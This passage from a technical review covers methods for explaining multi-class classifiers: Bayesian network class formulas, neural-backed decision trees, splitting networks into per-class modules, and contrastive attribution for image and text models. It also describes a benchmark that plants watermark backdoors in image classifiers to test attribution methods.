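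Izza and colleagues describe the resulting time savings as modest, typically a few seconds, though larger on some data sets with thousands of features. They left the other group's software, PyXAI, out of their comparison because they report that it sometimes returns incorrect explanations. Because the two groups compete, an independent comparison would be useful.

Deeper trees are a more serious obstacle. Izza and colleagues recommend their method for trees of depth 6 or less and expect the logical encoding to become intractable at a depth of about 8 to 10. In *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva agree that these methods often fail as trees become deeper and more numerous, and propose replacing the trees with a simpler kind of model. Neither set of experiments went beyond 11 classes, so it is unknown how the methods would perform with 1,000.

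### One formula per class in Bayesian networks

In *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Zhang and Darwiche (2026) work out in advance which inputs belong to each class. A Bayesian network is a graph in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Naive Bayes is the simplest case, with the class pointing to every feature. Such a model calculates with probabilities but assigns each input a single class, so a logical formula, called the class formula, can describe exactly the inputs that receive a given class.

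The algorithm builds the formula for a class by fixing some of the features and comparing the class with each rival. Other variables in the network link the fixed features to the rest. If one rival is at least as probable as the class for every state of those linking variables, the class can't win whatever values the remaining features take, so the algorithm doesn't need to try them. It can conclude that the class has already won only if the class is more probable than every rival in every state. As in the K − 1 checks, one rival is enough to rule out a win, but proving a win requires comparing the class with all of them.

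The worked example is a model that diagnoses one of three disease types, numbered 0, 1 and 2, from blood pressure, heart rate and a CT scan. Blood pressure and heart rate can each be low, normal or high, and the scan is positive or negative, which makes 18 possible inputs. A patient with high blood pressure, a normal heart rate and a positive scan gets a diagnosis of type 2. There are two sufficient reasons, which can allow a range of values for a feature:

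- Blood pressure is low or high, and heart rate is normal or high.
- Blood pressure is high, and the scan is positive.

To ask why the diagnosis isn't type 0, Zhang and Darwiche merge types 1 and 2 into a new class, "not type 0", whose formula is the negation of the formula for type 0. The question becomes one-vs-rest, with two possible answers, so any change that takes the patient out of the new class must lead to type 0. This avoids the problem in the pneumonia example, where a rival could overtake the winner and still not become the prediction.

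| Question | Minimal changes that alter the answer |
|---|---|
| Why type 2? | Normal blood pressure |
| | Negative scan and low heart rate |
| Why not type 0? | Negative scan and low heart rate |
| | Low heart rate, and low or normal blood pressure |
| | Normal blood pressure and negative scan |

Changing only the patient's blood pressure to normal is enough to rule out type 2, and the diagnosis becomes type 1. A diagnosis of type 0 would require two changes. Explaining only "why type 2?" would therefore give a doctor worried about type 0 the wrong idea of how close the patient was to that diagnosis.

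Zhang and Darwiche tested the algorithm on 554 problems from five networks, with up to 30 features and a limit of four hours per problem. It solved 492 of them, compared with 166 for the best earlier algorithm. On one problem with 22 features, the time fell from 24,374 seconds to 30, and the resulting formula covered about 4.2 million possible inputs with 2,453 nodes. The worst-case time still grows exponentially with a measure of how densely the variables are connected and how the features are spread across the network.

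Every problem in this benchmark had just two classes, because the earlier algorithm can't handle more. The only test with several classes is the 18-input example, which is small enough to check by hand.

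## Networks rebuilt as class trees or one module per class

Researchers can also rebuild a classifier so that it predicts by making small, readable decisions. They have turned networks into class trees and into sets of modules, with one module per class. They usually judge the rebuilt network by its accuracy, but separate evidence is needed to show that it makes the same predictions as the original, and that it makes them in the same way.

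### Turning the last layer into a tree

The idea of explaining a network with a tree dates from the 1990s. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes an early algorithm called TREPAN, which labelled examples with a trained network's predictions and grew a decision tree to match those labels. The goal was high fidelity, where fidelity is the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network agree. This worked for networks with few hidden layers, but ordinary decision trees are too simple to imitate deep networks.

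Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, keep the deep network and replace only its last layer. They call the result a neural-backed decision tree. The earlier layers of an image network convert a picture into a list of numbers, the features x. The last layer has a row of weights w_k for each class, and the logit of class k is the inner product of w_k and x (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results). The method builds a tree from these rows:

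1. Scale every row to the same length and cluster them, repeatedly joining the most similar classes or groups until they form a single tree.
2. Give each group its own weights, the average of its classes' rows.
3. For an input, score each branch by the inner product of its weights and x, and apply a softmax to the scores at each branching point to get branch probabilities.
4. Multiply the probabilities along each path, and predict the class with the largest product.
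5. Train the network with an extra loss that penalises it when the path to the correct class has a low probability.

The inner product of x with an average of rows equals the average of the logits, so the tree can be computed from the network's logits alone. But each decision then depends on a balance (a difference between average logits), so the tree is not exact.

For the patient with flu, this hardly matters, because the tree gives the viral branch a probability of 0.69 and the model's total is 0.70. But in the earlier case where flu has a probability of 0.699 and a cold 0.001, the tree gives the viral branch only 0.16. It then diagnoses pneumonia, with a probability of 0.56, although the model gives flu a much higher probability than any other class.

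The extra training in step 5 reduces this problem by teaching the network to produce logits that work well when averaged. The total loss is

β · (loss of the ordinary softmax) + ω · (loss of the path products),

where both terms are log-losses. The weight ω grows during training, because the tree loss slows learning early on, when the rows of weights mean little. Wan and colleagues retrained networks from scratch where they could reproduce the original accuracy, and otherwise fine-tuned existing ones. In both cases, the tree runs on a network with different weights from the original.

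### Accuracy with and without retraining

Wan and colleagues tested the trees on four sets of photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images in 10 and 100 classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes from ImageNet.

| Data set | Network | Original accuracy | Tree accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 94.97% | 94.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 97.62% | 97.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 75.92% | 77.09% |
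| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 82.09% | 82.97% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet18 | 64.13% | 64.23% |
| TinyImageNet | WideResNet | 67.65% | 67.72% |
| ImageNet | ResNet18 | 60.76% | 61.26% |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet | 77.23% | 76.60% |

These are good results for 2020, when competing tree methods usually lost several points or more. Wan and colleagues say that a classic decision tree on the same features loses up to 11 points, but their ResNet18 figures show losses of 1.0 point on CIFAR-10, 11.5 on CIFAR-100 and 12.0 on TinyImageNet. An older algorithm whose splits combine several features reached only 15.63% accuracy on TinyImageNet.

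However, the tree's accuracy depends heavily on the extra training. Without the tree loss, the ResNet18 tree scored 61.93% on CIFAR-100 and 45.51% on TinyImageNet, 14 and 19 points below the original network. An exact tree would have lost no accuracy, so the drop must come from averaging the logits.

The extra training also improves the network. With its ordinary last layer, the retrained ResNet18 scored 76.96% on CIFAR-100 and 66.55% on TinyImageNet. So nearly all of the tree's gain on CIFAR-100 comes from the extra training. On TinyImageNet, the tree is 2.3 points less accurate than the retrained network with its ordinary last layer.

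Wan and colleagues don't report how often the tree agrees with the original network, and the accuracies give only a wide range. On CIFAR-100, the two ResNet18 versions score 75.92% and 77.09%, so both are right on at least 53% of the test images, and they could disagree on anywhere from 1.2% to 47%. The actual disagreement is probably well below 47%, because similar networks tend to make similar mistakes, but someone would have to measure it before using the tree to explain the original.

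### Whether the node names mean anything

A path such as "animal, mammal, cat" looks like an explanation because of its names, and participants in Wan and colleagues' user surveys saw these names too. They come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by meaning. A program gives each group the narrowest WordNet concept that covers all its classes, so a group of dogs and cats is named "mammal". The program doesn't use any images, so a name is only a guess about what the node responds to.

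Wan and colleagues tested some of these guesses with images from classes that the network had never seen. For an "animal or vehicle" node, for example, they used images of classes such as elephants and checked which branch the node chose. In a CIFAR-10 tree built on WideResNet, that node chose the right branch for about 80% to 95% of such images. The next table gives results for four nodes in a ResNet18 tree. For comparison, the original network counts as correct if its predicted class belongs to the right group.

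| Node | Unseen classes | Original network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 71 | 66.08% | 74.79% |
| Placental or vertebrate | 36 | 45.50% | 54.89% |
| Carnivore or ungulate | 19 | 51.37% | 67.78% |
| Motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 69.33% | 77.78% |

The evidence is reasonable for "animal or vehicle" but weak for "placental or vertebrate", where guessing would get about half right if the two groups were the same size. Those two names also overlap, since placental mammals are vertebrates. Below the top of the tree, the comparison with the original network may also be slightly unfair, because the original can predict a class outside both groups, while the node has to choose one of the two.

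A node can also pass this test for the wrong reason. When Wan and colleagues ran photographs of seashores through a tree, it put 88% of them in a group of vehicles with blue surroundings, mostly as ships. The "vehicle" branch evidently responds to water too. Fish and boats can end up together in a tree because both appear in water, and WordNet has no noun for things found in water. In a tree built from a less accurate network, one group contained airplanes, cats and frogs.

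Wan and colleagues tested a few names in ten-class trees, but most of the 999 names in a tree for 1,000 classes would be untested. Even a correct name describes only how a node sorts images. The network computes all its features before the first decision in the tree, and every decision is calculated from the final logits. The path through the tree is therefore an order for reading the scores, and doesn't show that the network first recognised an animal and then worked out which one.

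### Cutting a network into modules

A class tree leaves the earlier layers intact. Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, instead split the whole network into one module per class, each of which separates its class from the rest. They wanted to reuse or replace parts of a network without retraining it, as programmers do with parts of a program.

To make a module for the digit 3, they run up to 1,000 training images of a 3 through the network. If a hidden unit is inactive for an image, they delete the weights into and out of it, but they stop before the last layer becomes too sparse. The remaining network outputs "3" for almost every image, so they run images of other digits and restore the weights that those images use. They then merge the nine other outputs into a single "not 3" by averaging their weights. To classify a new image, they run all ten modules.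 If exactly one outputs yes, they choose its class. Otherwise, they choose the class with the most confident yes.

They tried this on 16 small networks with one to four hidden layers, trained on images of digits, letters, clothes and Japanese characters. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 points on average, but that average includes losses of 1.57 and 2.14 points and a gain of 3.45, from 91.88% to 95.33%. The gain means that the modules' output differed from the original network's on at least 3.45% of the test images, and these differences are errors if the goal is to explain the original.

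Accuracy is also easy to preserve if the modules keep most of the network. If each module were a complete copy of the network that only averaged the outputs for the other classes, the module for the class with the highest logit would always be the most confident. The modules together would then reproduce every prediction, even though the computation for each class had not been separated from the rest.

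It therefore matters how much the modules share. Pan and Rajan measured this with the Jaccard index, which is 0 if two modules have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. The average for their final method was between 0.40 and 0.75, depending on the network. Another of their methods reduced the index to 0.05 or less for most networks, but its average accuracy was 22.93%.

When modules from two different networks were combined to tell a digit from a letter, their accuracy was on average 5.36 points lower than that of newly trained networks. The gap was much larger for some pairs. Modules for 3 and D told the two apart only 54.8% of the time, compared with 99.5% for a network trained on that task, and for 1 and I the figures were 57.0% and 96.3%. This suggests that a "3" module recognises what separates a 3 from the other nine digits rather than 3s in general, so an explanation based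 on it should name those alternatives.

Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, are harder to split into modules because they apply the same weights at every position in a picture. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, avoided this problem by switching off units at particular positions and leaving the shared weights unchanged. Across nine combinations of network and data set, the modules lost 1.77 points of accuracy on average. The largest drop was from 85.3% to 78.6%, on CIFAR-10. Their average Jaccard index was 0.63, but it measures overlap between each module and the whole network, so it isn't comparable with the earlier figures.

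### Networks trained to come apart

Ordinary training does not encourage a network to keep its classes separate, so more recent work changes the training. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (Ngo, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) adds three terms to the usual loss. The first encourages similar units to be active for images of the same class, the second encourages different units to be active for different classes, and the third keeps total activity low. After training, the module for a class consists of the units that are active for at least 90% of its training images.

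They compared this method, MODA, with three others on VGG16, an image network. GradSplitter and INCITE split a network after ordinary training, while MwT trains it with masks that switch units off. The accuracies in the table are averages over many smaller tasks, each using the modules for some of the classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Average module size, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
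| Ordinary network, not cut up | 95.2% | 78.2% | – |
| MODA | 94.5% | 78.2% | 2.7% |
| GradSplitter | 94.7% | 47.3% | 58.7% |
| INCITE | 73.8% | 39% | 52.0% |
| MwT, without retraining | 47.9% | 6.8% | 52.2% |

MODA is clearly the best of these with 100 classes, and it stayed within a point of ordinary networks on two 100-class subsets of ImageNet. The comparison puts MwT at a disadvantage because its designers intended users to retrain the combined modules.

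The small modules still share many of their weights. Ngo and colleagues report an average overlap of 1.4% on CIFAR-10, but they divide the shared weights by the size of the whole network. The average module is only 2.7% of the network, so it shares about half of its weights with another module, a Jaccard index of roughly 0.35. Two modules share more than 99% of the weights in each of the first three convolutional layers, but less than 0.15% in each of the last three. Separate modules could therefore explain how the later layers tell a bird from a cat, but the early layers would need a common explanation.

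MODA shows that a network can be both accurate and fairly modular. It doesn't show how an ordinary VGG16 works, because MODA produces a different network. This is a problem for someone who has to explain an existing network rather than choose which one to deploy.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) makes modules compete during training on 100 ImageNet classes. A router picks one module in each selected layer and switches off the rest. The paper measures specialisation by how much the choice of module reveals about the class. The last layer still chooses among all 100 classes at once, so the method doesn't split the final decision into smaller ones.

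### Agreement near the decision boundary

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that test accuracy is too weak a check on modules, and they instead measure the modules' agreement with the original network. They focus on the 20% of inputs with the smallest gap between the two highest logits, where a small change to the network is most likely to change the answer.

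Their method leaves the original weights alone and learns which units to switch off for each class, with half as the target. It learns from ordinary inputs and from inputs constructed to lie almost exactly on the boundary between two classes. The result passes their test if it meets three conditions:

- The combined modules disagree with the original on at most 10% of the close calls.
- No two modules have a Jaccard index above 0.5.
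- Every module is at least 30% smaller than the original network.

The language model BERT passed on DBPedia-14, a text data set with 14 classes, but the other three combinations of network and task failed. On DBPedia-14, the combined modules disagreed with the original on 5.2% of close calls, and the highest Jaccard index was 0.36. On news articles in four classes, BERT's modules disagreed on 21.3%. The modules of two image networks, ResNet-34 and DeiT, also disagreed too much with the originals on CIFAR-10.

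Lee and colleagues conclude that a network's architecture determines whether it can be taken apart, and that language models are more suitable than image models. This conclusion seems too strong, since BERT failed one of its two tasks and the text and image tests differ in much more than architecture. Another method might also succeed where theirs failed.

Their comparison of methods on DBPedia-14 is more convincing. Wanda, a method for shrinking language models, removes individual weights in one version and whole units in another.

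| Method | Disagreement on close calls | Highest Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' method | 5.2% | 0.36 |
| Wanda, removing single weights | 1.0% | 0.99 |
| Wanda, removing whole units | 38.0% | 0.99 |

The 14 modules in the first version of Wanda are practically the same network, so they can't show what is specific to each class. This is very close to the invented example in which every module is a complete copy. Yet this version would be the best choice if judged by agreement alone.

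Good overall agreement can also hide bad modules. In the successful BERT test, the best single module disagreed with the original on 1.7% of inputs near the boundary, the median one on 6.8% and the worst on 50.7%. When all 14 modules vote, the others can make up for a bad one. But someone who wants to know why BERT chose a particular class would probably look only at that class's module, and for one class it would be wrong on about half the inputs near the boundary.

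### What shared weights can show about mechanism

Even if a module always agrees with the original network, this shows only that its units are enough to produce the answer when the others are switched off. A more direct test of mechanism is to damage a class's module inside the original network and check that the network can no longer recognise that class but still recognises the others.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, apply a test of this kind to tasks rather than classes. They trained networks on 11 tasks from cognitive science and compared two of those tasks: responding in the direction opposite to a signal, and judging which of two signals is stronger. They looked for parts of the network whose removal would harm the first task but spare the second, and for parts with the reverse effect, then scored how clearly the two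 tasks could be separated.

In one type of network, most units took part in both tasks. Removing the units that seemed specialised gave a score of 0, so by that measure the network had no separate parts. But a network can also store information in combinations of units. When Saha and colleagues removed selected combinations instead, the score rose to 0.37, and to 0.47 with a more flexible choice of combinations. This suggests the two tasks were partly separate, although no division of the units could reveal that separation.

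The same could be true of classes. Pan and Rajan, Ngo and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues all divide networks by weights or units, so two modules with a high Jaccard index might still contain separate computations for their classes. One method couldn't divide the units of ResNet-34 and DeiT by class without changing too many answers, but this doesn't rule out dividing those networks into combinations of units.

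## Experiments on attribution in image and text classifiers

Rebuilding a whole network changes much of the computation that an explanation is meant to describe. Retraining only the last layer, with the earlier ones fixed, is a smaller intervention. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *How to Probe* to test whether a separate yes-or-no question for each class gives clearer heatmaps than a softmax.

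### The same features with two kinds of last layer

Gairola and colleagues took trained image networks, froze everything except the last layer, and trained that layer on ImageNet twice. One version used the usual softmax loss, −ln p_t, where t is the true class. The other passed each logit separately through the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns it into the probability of a "yes", and used the loss

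−ln σ(z_t) − Σ_{k≠t} ln(1 − σ(z_k)).

This loss splits the task into 1,000 one-vs-rest decisions that share one set of features. Unlike the softmax loss, it changes when the same amount is added to every logit.

The heatmaps were scored on grids of photographs from different classes. Each heatmap was computed for one class in the grid, and its score is the share of positive attribution that falls inside that class's photograph. In a two-by-two grid, a heatmap that spread its attribution evenly would score 25%.

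The first experiment showed how little a softmax layer constrains a class's score. It compared two last layers that made identical predictions because they differed only by a fixed vector added to every class's weights. For each layer, it explained the class "bighorn" with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each unit. The explanation scored 65.7% with one layer and 11.9% with the other.

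The next table compares the two losses on ResNet-50, again with layer-wise relevance propagation. MoCo v2, BYOL and DINO are methods for learning features from unlabelled images.

| How the frozen layers were trained | Grid score, softmax loss | Grid score, per-class loss | Accuracy, softmax loss | Accuracy, per-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% | 67.5% | 66.9% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% | 70.1% | 69.3% |
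| DINO | 52% | 92% | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| With ImageNet labels | 9% | 32% | 75.5% | 75.6% |

For CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, the score rose from 19% to 51%. These gains are large for a change that lowers accuracy by less than one point. Gairola and colleagues conclude that the training of the last layer matters much more than that of the layers below it. This conclusion seems too strong for this attribution method, because the scores with the per-class loss still range from 32% to 92% depending on the frozen layers.

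They suspect that the free shift in the softmax explains the poor scores, and the mathematics of training supports a version of this. Under the softmax loss, each training image changes the weights of class k in proportion to the correct answer (1 or 0) minus p_k. These differences sum to zero across the classes, so ordinary gradient descent keeps the average of the classes' weights at its starting value, which is usually near zero. A feature that raises some logits must then lower others by about the same total. The per-class loss has no such constraint and can give most classes a negative weight on a feature. A photograph of a dog would then count against "bighorn", whereas under the softmax loss it might count slightly in favor.

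The gains varied by model and attribution method. On ordinary ResNets with self-supervised features, neither GradCAM nor Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, improved consistently. On vision transformers trained with labels, the grid score rose by 15.7 points for one attribution method but by only 0.7 and 0.4 points for two others.

A deeper classifier on the frozen features can also improve both accuracy and the grid score, depending on the type of layer. With three B-cos layers, which reward weights that line up with their input, the DINO network's accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.1%. Its grid score rose from 70% to 89% with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Three ordinary layers also raised accuracy, but they often lowered the grid score.

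### Localization and faithfulness

A high grid score shows that the heatmap points to the right photograph, but not that it is faithful to the model. Wan and colleagues' tree grouped seashore pictures with ships, so a faithful heatmap for "ship" in such a network might well highlight the water. A test that rewards only attribution inside a box drawn around the ship would score that heatmap below an unfaithful one that highlights only the ship. The grid test doesn't penalize highlighting the water, since it is in the ship's photograph, but a grid of unrelated photographs is unlike anything the network saw in training.

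Gairola and colleagues also tested single photographs with boxes around the objects, where the benefit was much smaller. On vision transformers, switching from the softmax loss to the per-class loss changed the score by between −0.7 and +2.3 points, depending on the attribution method, the training and the size of the box. Most of the improvement is therefore in distinguishing one class's photograph from another's, which is the purpose of a class-specific heatmap.

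In their closest test of faithfulness, they remove pixels, starting with the least important, and record how long the prediction stays the same. For ordinary ResNets, the per-class loss gave consistently more stable predictions only with layer-wise relevance propagation, and results for other methods were mixed. As with Oh and Noh's retrained copies, the better heatmaps explain the retrained classifier, not the softmax version.

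### Weighing the rivals

Retraining is unnecessary if the attribution explains a comparison between the logits that the network already has. In 2022, Wang and Wang proposed a method of this kind, weighted contrast, in a paper called "Why Not Other Classes?". It takes the attribution for the target class t and subtracts a weighted average of the attributions for all the others:

φ_t − Σ_{s≠t} α_s φ_s, with α_s = exp(z_s) / Σ_{k≠t} exp(z_k).

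The weight α_s is the probability of class s once t is ruled out. For the patient with flu, the weights are 0.4 for a cold, 0.4 for pneumonia and 0.2 for strep throat.

If φ is a gradient, this formula is the gradient of the log-odds of t against all other classes pooled, because

ln[p_t/(1 − p_t)] = z_t − ln Σ_{s≠t} exp(z_s).

Weighted contrast is proportional to the gradient of the probability p_t, with the factor p_t(1 − p_t). It is therefore a one-vs-rest explanation, and most gradient-based methods can produce it by starting from the softmax output instead of the logit.

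Two simpler comparisons subtract either the average of the other logits or only the highest. The choice matters in the patient example. Suppose each unit of cough strength adds 1 to the logits of flu, cold and pneumonia.

| Score to explain | Effect of the cough on flu's score |
|---|---|
| Flu's logit alone | 1 |
| Flu's logit minus the average of the others | 0.33 |
| Flu's logit minus the highest other logit | 0 |
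| Weighted contrast | 0.2 |

The average gives strep throat the same weight as a cold, although the model assigns it half the probability. With 1,000 classes, nearly all of the average comes from classes with very low predicted probabilities.

In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the main experiments with their own code. In the first, they used nine networks and changed the pixels of ImageNet photographs very slightly in the direction each explanation indicated. Weighted contrast and the comparison with the highest rival raised the target's probability and the accuracy, while the plain logit and the comparison with the average mainly raised the logit. These results agree with the original paper, but they are weak evidence that the explanations are good, because the gradient of a probability is by definition the direction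 in which small changes raise it fastest.

The second experiment is more informative. Eriksson and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. They selected images where the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two species, they kept only the regions with positive attribution, blurred the rest, and measured that species' share of the two species' combined probability. They blurred equal areas for both explanations so that neither had an advantage.

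| Heatmap method | Species explained | Share before blurring | After, plain logit | After, weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | Most likely | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| GradCAM | Second | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| XGradCAM | Most likely | 0.712 | 0.733 | 0.847 |
| XGradCAM | Second | 0.288 | 0.504 | 0.785 |

With GradCAM and weighted contrast, the regions in favour of the second species were enough to put it clearly ahead of the first. The regions found using the plain logit raised the second species' share but left it behind, probably because many of them showed features that both birds have. The measure compares two classes, so it suits a contrastive method, but telling two similar birds apart is a realistic reason to want an explanation.

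Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the published heatmaps. Theirs had much larger negative areas, perhaps because the original paper didn't describe how the heatmaps were drawn. They also found errors in an equation, and learned from Wang and Wang that the first experiment had allowed pixel changes three times as large as the paper reported. They applied the method to XGradCAM without difficulty. With FullGrad, which also counts the contributions of the network's constant terms, every heatmap was entirely negative until they rescaled it.

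### Heatmaps from a network trained to mislead

Explaining a difference between logits protects against the manipulation that Lerma and Lucas demonstrated, in which a term shared by all the logits distorts every class's heatmap without changing the probabilities. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, tested such differences against a broader attack. They fine-tuned four ImageNet networks for one epoch, adding a penalty that pushed the heatmaps towards the edges of the image, where there is usually nothing of interest.

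GradCAM averages the gradient of a class's logit over each of the network's feature maps, uses these averages as weights, and adds up the weighted maps. DiffGradCAM replaces the logit z_c with z_c − β, and Piland and colleagues tried three choices of β for C classes:

- the average of the other logits;
- the highest of the other logits;
- ln[(1/(C − 1)) Σ_{k≠c} exp(z_k)], the log-sum-exp version.

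The constant factor 1/(C − 1) drops out of the gradient, so the log-sum-exp version explains the same quantity as weighted contrast. All three take about as long to compute as GradCAM.

The table gives the average squared difference between the heatmaps of the original and the fine-tuned network over 5,000 images, with all heatmaps scaled from 0 to 1. Lower values mean the attack changed the heatmaps less. GradCAM++ is a variant of GradCAM that weights each position separately.

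| Heatmap method | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| Minus the average | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Minus the highest | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.086 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| GradCAM++ minus the average | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

Piland and colleagues overstate these results when they describe their method as not susceptible to this kind of attack. Subtracting the average helped a great deal on three networks and slightly hurt on ConvNeXt. On those three networks, GradCAM++ without contrast did about as well as the best contrastive version of GradCAM, and adding contrast to GradCAM++ changed little. An attacker could also aim the fine-tuning at the logit difference itself.

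On the original networks, subtracting the average made almost no difference to GradCAM (the average squared difference was below 0.001), as expected if softmax training leaves the average of the classes' weights near zero. After the attack, GradCAM with and without the subtraction differed a lot on three of the networks. The attack on those three apparently worked largely by shifting all the logits together, which subtracting the average undoes.

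Piland and colleagues count the match with GradCAM as an advantage, because users can switch methods without seeing different pictures. It is a drawback for anyone with a contrastive question, because a heatmap indistinguishable from GradCAM's doesn't explain why the network chose one bird over a similar one. The version that matches GradCAM resisted the attack best, but it is the least contrastive of the three. The other two differed from GradCAM on the original networks, by an average of 0.054 across the four for the log-sum-exp version and by more for the highest-rival version. Eriksson and colleagues also found that only those two comparisons gave noticeably different explanations.

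### Concepts that separate two similar classes

A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of. If a heatmap for "beagle" covers the dog's head, the network might be using the ears, the colour or the shape of the muzzle. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) attributes the difference between two logits to visual concepts that an algorithm extracts from the network.

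They collect the network's activations for images of one class in a late layer and factor them into ten directions, with no negative numbers allowed. Each direction is a concept, and a person can guess its meaning from the image crops that activate it most. For an image x, let u_i be the amount of concept i. The score of the concept for class a against class b is its share, by integrated gradients, of the margin z_a − z_b, starting from an input with no concepts at all. If only a linear last layer follows the concepts, the integral reduces to a product,

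score of concept i = u_i · (w_a − w_b)·c_i,

where w_a and w_b are the two classes' weights and c_i is the direction of the concept. A positive score favours a, and a negative one favours b.

The main example compares beagles with English foxhounds, which the ResNet-50 often confuses. One of the ten beagle concepts strongly favoured the foxhound. Another was among the most important for "beagle" in general but contributed little to this comparison, because it raised both logits. The network seldom confuses beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks. In that comparison, the same concept counted for more, and several others also clearly favoured the beagle. An ordinary importance score for "beagle" would be the same in both comparisons.

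Visser and colleagues then removed the two top-ranked concepts from the activations for 202 pairs of ImageNet classes. This moved the margin further in the predicted direction than removing random concepts did. The advantage over removing concepts chosen by their ordinary importance for the class was clearest for concepts that favour the rival class. The direction of the effect is unsurprising, because with a linear last layer and no negative activations, removing a single concept must move the margin opposite to the sign of the concept's score. The test therefore mostly checks the ranking.

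Visser and colleagues also tested whether removing the top concepts changed only the log-odds of the chosen pair or also those of a broader group, such as dogs against everything else, with the group's logits pooled as a union. For close pairs such as beagle and foxhound, the broader log-odds changed too. The concepts evidently contain a good deal of information about dogs in general, even though the method had picked them to separate two breeds. This may be a limit of extracting only ten concepts from images of one class. They caution that the extracted concepts reproduce the activations imperfectly, so the ranking and sign of a score are more reliable than its size.

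### Contrasts between labels in text

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, had used the same difference of weights for text. A text classifier turns its input into a list of numbers h, and the logit difference between classes a and b is u·h, where u = w_a − w_b. They keep only the part of h that lies along u,

C(h) = u (u·h)/(u·u),

and discard everything that affects the two classes equally. To measure the role of a feature, they remove it from the input or from h and compute

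δ = p_a/(p_a + p_b) − q_a/(q_a + q_b),

where p is the model's probabilities before the removal and q its probabilities after. This is a few-output restriction to two classes. It depends only on the logit difference, which the projection C(h) preserves, so δ comes out the same with or without the projection. The numbers below are therefore ordinary removal effects, measured on a pair of classes.

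The first classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or is neutral. Such models tend to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first. Jacovi and colleagues removed the information about this overlap from the last layer of RoBERTa, a language model, after it had been fine-tuned on the MultiNLI data set. The model's preference for entailment fell by 0.433 relative to neutral but by only 0.006 relative to contradiction, so the overlap served almost entirely to rule out "neutral". Paraphrasing sentences to include a negation, without changing their meaning, instead shifted the model towards contradiction, by 0.195 relative to entailment and by 0.051 relative to neutral.

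The second classifier assigns short biographies to 27 professions, and the choice of rival profession matters even more here. Removing gender information from the last layer most affected the decision between paralegal and attorney.

| Predicted profession | Rival | Effect of removing gender | Men in predicted profession | Men in rival profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | Attorney | 0.804 | 9% | 62% |
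| Professor | Teacher | 0.225 | 55% | 41% |
| Accountant | Psychologist | 0.108 | 63% | 37% |
| Nurse | Physician | 0.084 | 9% | 47% |

Some related professions, such as paralegal and attorney, have different proportions of men and women. Jacovi and colleagues masked the names and pronouns in the text of biographies. For biographies that the model labelled "paralegal", this lowered the model's preference for that label over "attorney" by 0.105, over "accountant" by 0.012 and over "composer" by 0.0002. An auditor who compared "paralegal" with a random other profession would probably conclude that gender hardly affects the model's decision.

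The gap between 0.804 and 0.105 should be interpreted with caution. Masking leaves other clues to gender in the text, whereas removing gender from the last layer deletes every direction from which a linear classifier can detect it and may also delete related information about the professions. The model's actual reliance on gender could lie anywhere between the two results, but both interventions identify the same pair. Neither intervention shows how earlier layers use gender, because C(h) and the removal both act only on the last layer.

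### Planted triggers as a known answer

None of these tests has a known correct explanation to compare with. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues create one by planting a backdoor in the network (*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, 2024). They add a faint watermark to some training images and label those images with a chosen class, so that the network learns to assign any image with the watermark to that class. Because the watermark is known to cause the prediction, a good attribution method should rank the watermark's pixels highest, and replacing the top-ranked pixels with those of the clean image should restore the original prediction.

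They used this to compare logits with softmax probabilities as the score to explain, for nine attribution methods on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of traffic signs. No single choice was best:

- GradCAM and FullGrad did better with probabilities.
- Methods that integrate gradients along a path did better with logits.
- Methods that use gradients at the input itself found more of the watermark with logits, but varied in how well they restored the prediction.

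The differences shrank as the number of classes grew. Gradient methods also did better when Yang and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions. This is a problem for contrastive explanations, which use the sign to show which class a feature favours.

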